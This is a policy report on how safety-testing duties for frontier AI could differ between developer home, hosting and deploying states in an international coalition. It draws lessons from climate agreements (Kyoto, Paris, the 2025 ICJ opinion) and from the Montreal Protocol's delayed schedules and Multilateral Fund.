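# Safety testing conditions for states with and without frontier AI developers in international AI coalitions

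## The three kinds of state and what a testing condition asks of them

A testing condition is a duty on AI safety testing that a state must accept to join a coalition. It applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Regulators usually identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them ("training compute"), by tested capability, or by both. Few companies build such models, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Most governments that might join a coalition on AI safety have no such company in their jurisdiction. Should these states have to meet the same testing condition as the United States or China?

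A single testing condition for all members is simple to write and leaves no member state where developers can avoid the rules. It also covers a state that has no developer today but gains one in three years. But many of the requirements make sense only where there is a developer to test, and a small state that must build a testing institute before it can join may decide to stay out. The weight of each argument depends on the state's role and on which part of the testing condition is being considered.

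### Developer home, hosting and deploying states

A developer home state has legal authority over a company that trains frontier AI. A hosting state has data centres on its territory that train or run frontier AI owned by companies based elsewhere. In a deploying state, public bodies, firms and citizens use frontier AI that companies build and run elsewhere.

A state can be of all three kinds at once, as Britain is. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, American cloud companies run data centres in Britain, and British ministries and firms use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The labels therefore describe roles that a state can combine, and a treaty that assigns each country to only one of three lists will misclassify some of them.

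Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, a series for the Oxford law faculty's blog, drew a similar line between "developer states" and "deployer states". They counted perhaps two to four genuine developer states and put most of the world among the deployers. They placed in a grey zone the countries whose companies fine-tune models, meaning they take someone else's model and train it further. On their preferred reading of the European Union's AI Act, a company that does ordinary fine-tuning remains a deployer, but one that removes a model's safeguards becomes a developer. A state can therefore gain a developer even if nobody there has trained a model from scratch.

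Some governments are trying to change their role. Fortune (2026) listed Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries pursuing "sovereign AI", which includes powerful models from local companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them is likely to match American or Chinese capabilities alone. Still, a coalition that gives lighter duties to states without developers needs a graduation rule, which moves a state to heavier duties when its circumstances change.

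### Which state a company belongs to

Legal authority over a company can rest on its place of incorporation, its parent company's nationality, where it trains its models or where it releases them. For an American-owned company that trains in Texas, the first three all give authority to the United States, but for several well-known developers they give it to more than one country.

Google DeepMind began as a London start-up, and Google bought it in 2014. British law applies to its London operation, but its American parent has the final say over what it releases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts DeepMind's research under Google. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has an agreement to evaluate Google DeepMind's models before release.

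Mistral is a French company with no foreign parent, and it has a 40-megawatt training site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, according to w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026). So far every rule except release points to France. But Mistral is also equipping a data centre at Borlänge in Sweden, its first outside France. *Mistral AI* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that the site should open in 2027 and help develop and run the company's next models. If Mistral trains a model there, a place-of-training rule would assign the model to Sweden, whose inspectors could enter the building, but an incorporation rule would assign it to France, whose courts could summon the directors.

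The Toronto developer Cohere signed an agreement in September 2026 to combine with the German developer Aleph Alpha, and it plans headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI giants* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the deal still needed regulatory approval and that the companies expected to close it before the end of the year. A source had told the same outlet in April that Cohere, the larger of the two, was in effect buying Aleph Alpha. If so, a parent-company rule would assign the combined company to Canada. A head-office rule would assign it to both Canada and Germany, so the treaty would have to settle which of them orders a test.

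Release differs from the others because a developer that sells worldwide releases its model almost everywhere. A release rule therefore gives every deploying state a claim on every developer. The EU's AI Act relies partly on such a claim, because it applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. The claim may be of little use to a small state, which, as Hacker and colleagues point out, usually cannot reach the people responsible or the company's assets.

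Mapping the AI supply chain raises the same difficulty. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records where the suppliers of 137 inputs to AI have their headquarters and where production takes place. Swiss-based companies supply nine of these inputs, but only one of them is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one input, while four are produced in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a production site establishes government control on its own, and the same caution applies to frontier developers. If a coalition adopts a single rule for attributing developers to states, companies have a reason to arrange their affairs around it. If it adopts several, two or three members will have authority over the same model and will need to accept one another's tests or repeat them.

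### How few developer home states there are

Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 of the notable AI models that appeared in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five. Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong have one each. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. These figures probably overstate the number of countries at the frontier, because a model can count as notable for its historical significance or its citations. A country also gets credit for a model when at least one author of the model's paper works at an institution based there, so one model can count for several countries.

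The field is even narrower when measured by training compute. In August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models, according to a chart kept by the writer Dror Poleg. Whether France or Canada counts as a developer home state depends on the threshold a coalition sets. The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, for instance, is lower than those in American state bills.

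Computing capacity is distributed in much the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), citing the same research, reports that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Smuggling also makes China's total compute hard to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of it at the end of 2025.

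AI compute can be located in one country and owned by a company from another. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centres are in other countries, which makes those countries hosting states.

If the United States and China both agreed to make their developers submit to tests, the tests would cover nearly all frontier AI development. If neither agreed, the coalition's other members could reach the leading developers only through data centres and markets.

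### What a frontier safety test involves

A frontier safety test is meant to find out what serious harm a model could do or help someone do. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that all the American state bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI. The European rules add wider harms, such as large-scale manipulation.

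In a typical cyberattack test, the testers give the model tools and a practice network cut off from the internet, set it a target, and record how far it gets without help. For biological weapons, they might ask it to solve problems that come up in laboratory work, or compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. These tests have no natural pass mark, because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who repair them as well as to attackers. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what level of capability requires extra safeguards, and a model "fails" when it reaches that level and the safeguards are missing or don't hold.

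Testers can examine a model during training, before release or after release. Testing before release matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), because nobody can recall them once other people have copies.

The testers may be the developer's own staff, a government institute or an outside company, and legislators disagree about how far to trust developers to test their own models. Illinois requires developers to bring in outside evaluators. California and New York considered the same requirement but dropped it, and the text of the EU's AI Act does not contain it. Testing by the American government is voluntary. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find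 thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable systems before release. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme.

How much a test can reveal depends heavily on the tester's access to the model. A tester with an ordinary customer's account sees the model refuse dangerous requests, and learns little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. Better access might mean a version without refusals, a view of the model's written reasoning, or the weights. The developer decides which of these to offer, and its home state can overrule it. CSIS notes that on June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Even a highly skilled foreign testing institute can do little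 about such an order.

### Five duties inside one condition

"Safety testing" in a treaty could commit a state to any of five things:

1. It makes the developers under its authority submit their models to tests.
2. It runs the tests, or supervises whoever runs them.
3. It acts when a model fails, for instance by delaying the release or ordering stronger safeguards.
4. It recognises the results of tests that another member has run or supervised, in place of its own.
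5. It collects reports of serious incidents and passes them to the other members.

The duty to make developers submit to testing has no immediate effect in a state without a developer. Such a state can still pass the law in case a company moves there, but nobody has to obey it on the day it takes effect. The state also has no developer's tests to supervise. Running tests is a less clear-cut case, because a government institute can examine a foreign model if the developer gives it access. If a treaty required every member to run tests, each member's compliance would depend on companies and home states that it does not control.

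Every state can act on a failed test, but their powers are unequal. A developer's home state can forbid the release altogether. A hosting state can order a data centre on its territory to stop running the model, and a deploying state can keep it out of public procurement or penalise local firms that use it. Hacker and colleagues see this power over local deployers as the main source of influence for states without developers. Even home states have been wary of the strongest measures. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement.

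Recognition matters most to the states that cannot test for themselves. They must rely on an institute in Washington, London or Beijing, so they have reason to ask how that institute works before they promise to accept its results. A developer home state has a different concern, because the promise may require it to let in a rival's model based on the rival's own tests.

Any state may have incidents to report, because harm can come to light wherever people use a model. Existing laws require companies to report incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours, while California and the EU's code of practice set deadlines according to severity. A coalition would also have to require governments to share the reports they receive, and a deploying state may well be the first to receive one.

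### How duties can differ, and why

Differentiated obligations are duties under one agreement that differ between groups of members. They can differ in content, as when only developer home states have to run a testing institute. They can also differ in timing, as when every member must set up incident reporting but those without an AI regulator get three extra years. Or all members can have the same duty and deadline, but some get support, such as money, training or the loan of testers.

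Negotiators who want such differences usually appeal to contribution or to capacity. The argument from contribution is that a state whose companies create more of the risk owes more towards controlling it. Capacity is what a state is able to do, which for AI testing includes legal reach over a developer, skilled staff and computing power. The United States has a lot of both, but a state can have much more of one than the other. Britain has had a state testing institute since 2023, yet Stanford HAI credits it with a single notable model in 2025. A small country that attracted one large developer would contribute heavily to the risk and have hardly anyone able to test for it.

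The two arguments also support different remedies. If a state lacks testers, time and money can fix that, so weak technical capacity is a reason for a later deadline or for help, but a poor reason for a permanent exemption. If a state has no developer, it will have no models to submit however much help it receives, so its duties will naturally differ in content. Contribution is harder to apply than it looks because hosting and deploying states also add to the risk. A data centre that runs a dangerous model contributes to whatever the model does, and so does a ministry that connects the model to a power grid.

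No coalition yet requires states to accept binding testing conditions in order to join, and the declarations on frontier AI that governments signed in 2026 did not change that. So evidence on how unequal duties work in practice has to come from regimes for other problems, such as climate change, the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and banking, and from proposals for AI agreements.

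## Climate agreements: from fixed lists of countries to self-chosen duties

Climate negotiators have argued since the early 1990s about whether every state should have the same duties. Their early agreements listed certain states and gave them heavier duties. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the lists and let each state choose its own target. Both designs apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means.

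### The Rio Declaration and the 1992 lists

Governments adopted the Rio Declaration, a set of 27 principles on environment and development, at the Earth Summit in June 1992. Principle 7 gives states common but differentiated responsibilities because they have contributed unequally to environmental damage. Developed countries also acknowledge in it a responsibility based on both the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. Although the declaration is not binding, the United States stated on record that it did not accept any interpretation of Principle 7 that would create obligations or liabilities for it, or lessen the responsibilities of developing countries.

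The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the later climate agreements, opened for signature at the same summit. Its preamble, in the text issued by the United Nations (1992), attributes the largest share of past and current emissions to developed countries, and Article 3 calls on them to take the lead. Article 4 sets out the duties themselves. The International Court of Justice went through them in July 2025 in an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, which the United Nations published as a General Assembly document. There are three levels:

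- Every party publishes an inventory of its emissions, runs a national programme to limit them, and reports on what it has done.
- Parties in Annex I, which lists the industrialised countries and the former communist states of Europe, also adopt policies that limit emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels.
- Parties in Annex II, which lists the richer members of Annex I, also provide developing countries with money and technology.

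### Where contribution and capability point to different states

The convention's full phrase, "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", covers both usual grounds for unequal duties, contribution to the problem and capacity to address it. In 1992 both grounds applied mostly to the same countries, because the states that had burned the most coal and oil had also grown rich by doing so.

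Some states were already exceptions. The drafters put Russia and Ukraine in Annex I because they had emitted a great deal, but left them out of Annex II because their economies were collapsing and they had no money to give. Singapore was prosperous but had a small share of past emissions. It appeared in neither annex, although it could afford more than several states that did.

A state's contribution also depends on how one counts it. India is now among the largest emitters by annual total, but its emissions per person are low. The period counted matters too. The court cited a finding by the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, that 58% of all human emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019 came before 1990. A ranking of states by their emissions up to 1990 would therefore leave out the other 42%.

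The reason a state owes money affects what other states can demand of it. A payment that a rich state owes because it caused damage resembles compensation, while one it owes because it can afford to pay is closer to aid and leaves it more room to decide how much to give. The United States had this difference in mind when it rejected liability at Rio. The court also declined to treat the "polluter pays" principle as part of the law between states on climate change, because no climate treaty contains it.

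### Kyoto: binding targets for some states only

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 turned the general aim for Annex I states into binding targets. These covered 37 industrialised and former communist states and the European Union, and averaged 5% below 1990 emissions over 2008 to 2012. The EU had to cut emissions by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Canada and Japan by 6%, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Developing countries had no targets.

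The US Senate had objected to this arrangement before the negotiators reached Kyoto. On July 25, 1997, it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution opposed any protocol that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for Annex I states unless developing countries also took on new, scheduled commitments in the same period. The vote had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

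Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, but its emissions rose. In December 2011 it gave notice that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. The environment minister, Peter Kent, argued that the protocol could not work because it did not cover the United States and China, the two largest emitters. He also said that if Canada stayed, it would have to buy billions of dollars' worth of emission credits to make up for missing its target.

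Meanwhile, emissions grew fastest in the states without targets. China passed the United States as the largest annual emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006. The countries outside Annex I produced roughly a third of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990 and more than half by 2010. The preamble to the 1992 convention had said that their share would grow, but the lists hardly changed. According to the United Nations treaty record, Turkey was removed from Annex II in 2001, and Annex I gained Malta in 2010 and Cyprus in 2013. South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf oil states stayed off both lists.

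The convention's amendment rule explains much of this. The parties can add a state to Annex I or II only with that state's approval. Joining Annex I would have brought a government heavier duties and some prestige, and few governments thought the prestige was worth the duties.

The Kyoto Protocol's second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, covered fewer countries. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to take part. The amendment setting these targets entered into force on December 31, 2020, the last day of the period. The parties have not agreed on any new targets under the protocol since.

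### Paris: one set of duties, with the content left to each state

The Paris Agreement has no annexes that divide its parties. Under Article 4, every party must prepare a "nationally determined contribution", which is a plan with a target for its own emissions, and submit a new one every five years. Each plan should go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". Every party must also take domestic measures aimed at meeting its target, but missing the target does not in itself breach the agreement.

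The Paris Agreement still differentiates between developed and developing countries, but more loosely. Article 2 repeats the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances". Article 4 says that developed countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, and it encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. Developed countries must still provide finance. But the agreement does not list which countries are developed, so a state's status can change without an amendment.

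Article 13 of the Paris Agreement creates a single reporting system, whereas the climate convention had separate ones for Annex I countries and the rest. It offers flexibility to developing countries "that need it in the light of their capacities". Under the detailed rules the parties agreed in 2018, for example, a state must normally report on seven greenhouse gases, but a developing country that needs flexibility may report on three, plus any others that its own target covers. The country must identify the rule it cannot meet, explain what capacity it lacks, and estimate when it will be able to comply. Outside reviewers may not challenge its decision to use the flexibility. Because flexibility applies rule by rule, a country can have full duties on some items and reduced duties on others.

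More than 190 parties joined the Paris Agreement, but getting them to join meant accepting weaker commitments, as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out. States can promise too little because they expect no penalty, and they hesitate to criticise one another because their own records are poor. The results so far support this criticism. Borenstein (2026) reports in *UN projections say world is losing ground* that the UN Environment Programme expects warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if every country does what it has promised, and 2.8°C on current policies. The agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Most of the shortfall would therefore remain even if every country kept its promises.

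### The court's reading of the principle

The International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on climate change on July 23, 2025. Such opinions do not bind states, but courts and negotiators take them seriously. The court said that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities guides the interpretation of other duties and creates no new duty on its own. It also said the principle applies beyond the treaties that mention it, because the general duty to prevent serious environmental harm depends on what each state can do.

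The court placed states on a spectrum from the most developed to the least developed, rather than in two groups. In between are states that have advanced considerably since 1992, some of which now have high emissions and the means to cut them. The court read the extra words in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement as recognizing that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static". The care expected of a state rises as it grows richer and more capable. Limited means may excuse a state from some measures, but the court said they cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

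The opinion also narrows the freedom that the Paris Agreement seemed to give states. The court held that all the plans taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C, rejecting several governments' argument that they could put whatever they liked in their plans. Each state must do its utmost, which the court judges by past emissions, level of development and national circumstances. In practice, it is not possible to tell from a collective total which state's plan is too weak.

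Judge Xue Hanqin of China objected that the spectrum distorts the foundation of the climate treaties. Wassim Dbouk, a climate negotiator and legal specialist, argued in ReliefWeb's *Whose Responsibility?* that the court acknowledged historical responsibility but gave it little practical effect, relying mainly on what states can do now. This weakens the position of poor countries that want finance as a matter of accountability. Dbouk also noted that states choose between the two grounds tactically. Wealthier developing countries invoke history to keep pressure on Europe and America, while European governments invoke present means to bring in other large emitters.

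### The United States leaves both agreements

The United States is outside the Paris Agreement for the second time. It first left in November 2020 and rejoined in early 2021. It gave notice again on January 27, 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice to the other parties. The country will also leave the 1992 climate convention on February 27, 2027, according to a further notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) called that exit unprecedented. Members of Congress travelled to the November 2026 climate summit in Türkiye to argue for renewed cooperation, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) noted that their visit did not change the country's status.

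The UN Environment Programme projects 0.1°C more warming by 2100 than it did the year before, and attributes the change to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. Emissions rose in 124 countries in 2025, and Borenstein reported that the United States accounted for 70% of the combined increase.

### Did differentiation weaken Kyoto or make it possible?

Critics of the lists can point to the reasons governments gave. The Senate objected that developing countries had no commitments, and Canada's minister objected that China and the United States had no targets in force. There was also a worry that if a steelmaker in a country with a target had to pay for its emissions and its rival elsewhere paid nothing, production might move without any benefit to the climate. The protocol also covered a smaller share of the problem each year, because the growth was in states outside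 it.

The argument for the lists is that the politics of the 1990s required them. Developing countries would not negotiate cuts of their own while rich countries had made none. When the parties decided to open the Kyoto talks in 1995, they agreed that the new instrument would contain no new commitments for states outside Annex I. A draft with targets for everyone would probably have lost China and India, and it might still not have won over the US Senate, whose resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy. Dbouk similarly considers the compromise between historical responsibility and rising ambition essential to the adoption of the Paris Agreement.

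American conduct since then is also evidence against the idea that unequal duties were the main obstacle. The Paris Agreement asked every country for a target and let each choose its own, which met much of the Senate's complaint about developing countries, yet the United States has left it twice. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that the United States probably stayed out of Kyoto mainly because Kyoto's targets were strict and collectively negotiated. The two explanations are hard to separate because those targets were both binding and unequal.

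Lighter duties for developing countries were defensible in 1992, when those countries had low emissions and little money. By 2010 the group included the world's largest emitter and several of the world's richest states, and nobody could move them out of it without their consent. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries delayed schedules and a fund to help them comply. It avoided part of this problem because the lighter duties had an end date.

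### AI proposals that draw on climate law

Several authors have applied parts of this history to AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) comes closest to the climate principle. It cites common but differentiated responsibilities and proposes matching states' AI duties to their level of development and technological capacity, within a system centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors mainly from Chinese institutes and companies.

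These two criteria lead to opposite results for China. Climate law has always placed it in the group with lighter duties because of its level of development, but its technological capacity would place it in the group with the heaviest AI duties, alongside the United States. A treaty that adopted both criteria without ranking them would reopen the dispute that the climate lists left unsettled. The proposal also gives no separate weight to contribution, although contribution is the easiest basis for justifying a testing duty for developers.

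The Paris Agreement appeals to people who doubt that states would accept binding limits. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposed an AI version in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. She would keep Paris's regular updates, broad participation and mutual pressure, and add the kind of verification found in nuclear agreements. Her proposal includes common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports, and independent testing of systems that could endanger cybersecurity, biological safety or critical infrastructure. She wants frontier states, middle powers and developing countries all to have a voice, but does not propose different duties for them. Independent testing would be a large change from the Paris model, which lets outsiders review a state's reports but not decide whether its target is good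 enough.

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) looks at the legal form of the 1992 climate convention, in which states agree on general aims and add detail in later protocols. It recommends a hybrid for AI, with a wide scope from the start and specific obligations only where states already agree. Safety testing could be one of those obligations if the home states of the large developers agreed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes up the precautionary principle, also from Rio, and considers whether it obliges states to regulate AI or merely permits them to. That question bears much more on whether states must act than on how they should divide the work.

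Developing countries have so far asked mainly for support. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025) reports that the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing states at the UN, want a meaningful part in AI governance, help building capacity, access to technology, and open-source systems suited to local needs. These requests are closer to the support that Annex II countries must provide than to the exemptions under Kyoto. A testing coalition that trained testers from states without an institute would meet some of these requests.

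### What carries over to testing

The reporting rules are the easiest part of the Paris Agreement to reuse. A coalition could require every member to collect and share reports of serious AI incidents. A member without the staff to do so could list the items it cannot yet provide, explain why, and say when it will provide them. A coalition might also let reviewers question a member's request for more time, which the Paris Agreement does not allow.

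Self-chosen targets suit safety testing much less well than emissions. If a country cuts its emissions by less than it should, the damage is spread over decades and other countries can make up some of the difference. But strict tests elsewhere do little to repair the harm if a developer's home state sets a lax standard and the company releases a dangerous model. Climate negotiators can also add up national promises in tonnes of carbon dioxide and compare the total with a temperature goal, whereas national testing standards have no common measure. A home state could choose its own testing methods, but the coalition would need to set the minimum standard they must meet.

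Developer home states meet both grounds for heavier duties, contribution and capacity, at least where capacity means legal authority over the company. But past activity matters less than in climate law. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still in the air, whereas a model from 2020 adds little to the danger from one released this year, unless others still use its published weights or methods. A state's contribution is therefore better measured by what its companies are doing now than by what they did in the past.

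A list of countries would go out of date sooner in AI than in climate agreements, where the lists took about fifteen years to become badly wrong. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at around seven months and notes that the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four. A company may also move its headquarters or be bought. Kyoto took more than seven years from adoption to enter into force. If ratifying an AI treaty took even half as long, a treaty that listed developers' home states could be obsolete before its first test. The graduation rule would therefore have to apply as soon as a state acquired a frontier developer, whether or not its government agreed.

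## The Montreal Protocol: the same duties, later and with funding

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Unlike Kyoto, which set no targets for developing countries, the Montreal Protocol gave them the same CFC targets as rich countries but a later deadline, and from 1990 it offered them money to meet it. Every UN member has joined. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

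### Who may delay, and within what limits

The delay comes from Article 5. Under the 1987 wording, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay compliance with each control by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person per year. Consumption means production plus imports, minus exports. The treaty did not define "developing country", so the parties drew up a list in 1989.

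The version now in force, also titled *Article 5* by the Ozone Secretariat, keeps the threshold and sets some limits. A state may use the delay only to meet its "basic domestic needs". During the delay, its consumption of the original chemicals may not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person. States that were already members had until January 1, 1999 to fall below the threshold.

A per-person threshold favours populous countries. For 1.2 billion people, roughly China's population in the mid-1990s, a threshold of 0.3 kilograms each comes to 360,000 tonnes a year. China therefore kept its delay even though it had become the world's largest producer and consumer of ozone-depleting substances by 1996 (Tieszen, 2010, *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*).

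### The two timetables

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* shows the CFC schedules side by side. Developed states froze their consumption in July 1989, cut it by 75% in 1994 and had to reach zero in 1996. The states with the delay, known as Article 5 states, froze theirs in July 1999, halved it by 2005 and had to reach zero in 2010. Both groups could ask for exemptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers.

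In 1990 the parties chose 2000 as the end date for developed states, which put the Article 5 date at 2010. In 1992 they moved the developed states' date up to 1996 but left the Article 5 date at 2010, so the final gap was fourteen years instead of ten.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many cooling systems. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Here the parties went further than two groups, as the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) and a summary by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, show:

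| Chemicals and states | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs, developed states | Freeze in 1989 | Zero from 1996 |
| CFCs, Article 5 states | Freeze in 1999 | Zero from 2010 |
| HFCs, most developed states | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut from 2036 |
| HFCs, Russia and four other former Soviet states | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% cut from 2036 |
| HFCs, most Article 5 states | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut from 2045 |
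| HFCs, ten hot Article 5 states | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut from 2047 |

The final duties for HFCs are thus similar but not identical, and the percentages also apply to different starting amounts. Most developed states measure their cuts from consumption in 2011 to 2013. Most Article 5 states measure theirs from consumption in 2020 to 2022, by which time many of them were using more HFCs. Both groups add an allowance for the older chemicals that HFCs were replacing, and the Article 5 allowance is larger.

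The ten hot countries are in the Middle East and South Asia and include India, Pakistan and the Gulf monarchies. They got extra time because some alternatives to HFCs work less well in high temperatures. Qatar, which could easily afford new air conditioners, is in the group because it shares this technical problem with its neighbours, not because of poverty or a small contribution.

HFC production and consumption began to fall in Article 5 states in 2023, six years before their first compulsory cut, according to the Ozone Secretariat's anniversary note, *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

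### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

In 1987 the rich states promised only to "facilitate" aid, but the 1990 London amendments required them to pay. Under the protocol's *Article 10*, developed states contribute to a Multilateral Fund in proportion to their UN dues. The fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 states, which are the extra costs they bear because of the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment for a different coolant, the fund can pay for that equipment but not for the rest of the factory. Under the parties' list of fundable costs, kept by the Ozone Secretariat, the fund must also take account of any savings from the change.

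The fund's executive committee has seven seats for developed states and seven for Article 5 states. If the full membership has to vote on the fund, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose terms on the other.

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts total pledges from 1991 to 2025 at $5.14 billion and approved spending at $4.49 billion. By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Some of the money pays for training technicians and customs officers, and for national ozone units, the small government offices that write the regulations and collect the data. At least in the early years, most of it went to businesses to convert their operations. *International Environment*, a 1997 audit by the US General Accounting Office, put that share at over 80%. Countries that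 use only small amounts of the chemicals have received about $350 million, compared with $3.7 billion for the larger users.

In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier rounds. The treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund* reported that the previous round, in 2023, had set a record of $1 billion. American delegates had argued that this was too much and that the committee would approve little more than half of it, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions* by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. The large carry-over somewhat supports their argument.

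If donors pay too little, they lose some of their power to enforce the treaty, because Article 5 ties compliance to funding. A state that has done everything practicable can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet a duty because the money or technology did not arrive. The other parties must then decide what to do at their next meeting, and until then nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that state over that duty.

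### Limits on trade with outsiders

States that stayed outside the treaty also faced trade restrictions. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the original chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting those chemicals to non-members in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to discourage exports of the technology for making them. A state that joined the protocol but rejected a later amendment counted as a non-member for the chemicals in that amendment.

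As an exception, members may trade as usual with a non-member if it submits its data and the parties find that it complies fully with the controls. The penalty therefore falls on states that refuse the limits, and a government that stays out for other reasons can avoid it.

Trade limits can give outsiders a reason to join and discourage companies from moving production to a country without controls. In a chapter on the protocol's trade rules, Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more.

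### How China and India came to join

The ten-year delay alone did not persuade many developing countries to join. Only 21 had ratified the protocol by January 1991 (Multilateral Fund, 2014). China and India, which both had CFC industries and fast-growing demand for refrigerators, refused to sign in 1987. They argued that the countries that had done most of the damage should do most to repair it. Tieszen, drawing on earlier studies of the negotiations, quotes a former senior Indian official who thought it "grossly unfair" to make poor countries pay for a problem that others had created. Early estimates of the aid they would need were $1.4 billion for China and almost $2 billion for India.

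At the London meeting the parties created a $160 million fund to operate until the permanent one took effect. China and India made their ratification conditional on an increase to $240 million. The increase came in stages. British ministers told Parliament that the parties had raised the fund to $200 million at the June 1991 meeting, where China announced that it would join (Hansard, 1991). India followed in 1992.

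One study that Tieszen cites calls the fund China's "dominant incentive" for joining. By July 2009 China had received $851 million, about a third of the fund's total payments. But China also wanted better technology for its industry, and it stood to lose export markets for goods that contained CFCs. The fund and the trade limits both encouraged China to join, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

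China and India could bargain this way because they could have undone the treaty's cuts by producing more CFCs. A small country that used few CFCs could not make that threat, and received much less.

### Leaving Article 5, or staying without the money

A country does not automatically lose Article 5 status when it becomes rich. Some have asked to give it up, as Slovenia did in 2000, Malta in 2004 and Romania in 2007, around the time each was joining the European Union, which had stricter ozone rules. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have kept the status but do not draw on the fund. They still get the later deadlines, and the Emirates are among the ten hot countries whose HFC limits start only in 2028.

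This separates two benefits that a single list would combine, so a country can have more time without taking money meant for poorer ones. But it relies on the restraint of the countries concerned, and China, now the world's second-largest economy, remains an Article 5 state. Each delay ends on a fixed date, but Article 5 status does not expire, and when the parties added HFCs in 2016, the same countries again received later deadlines.

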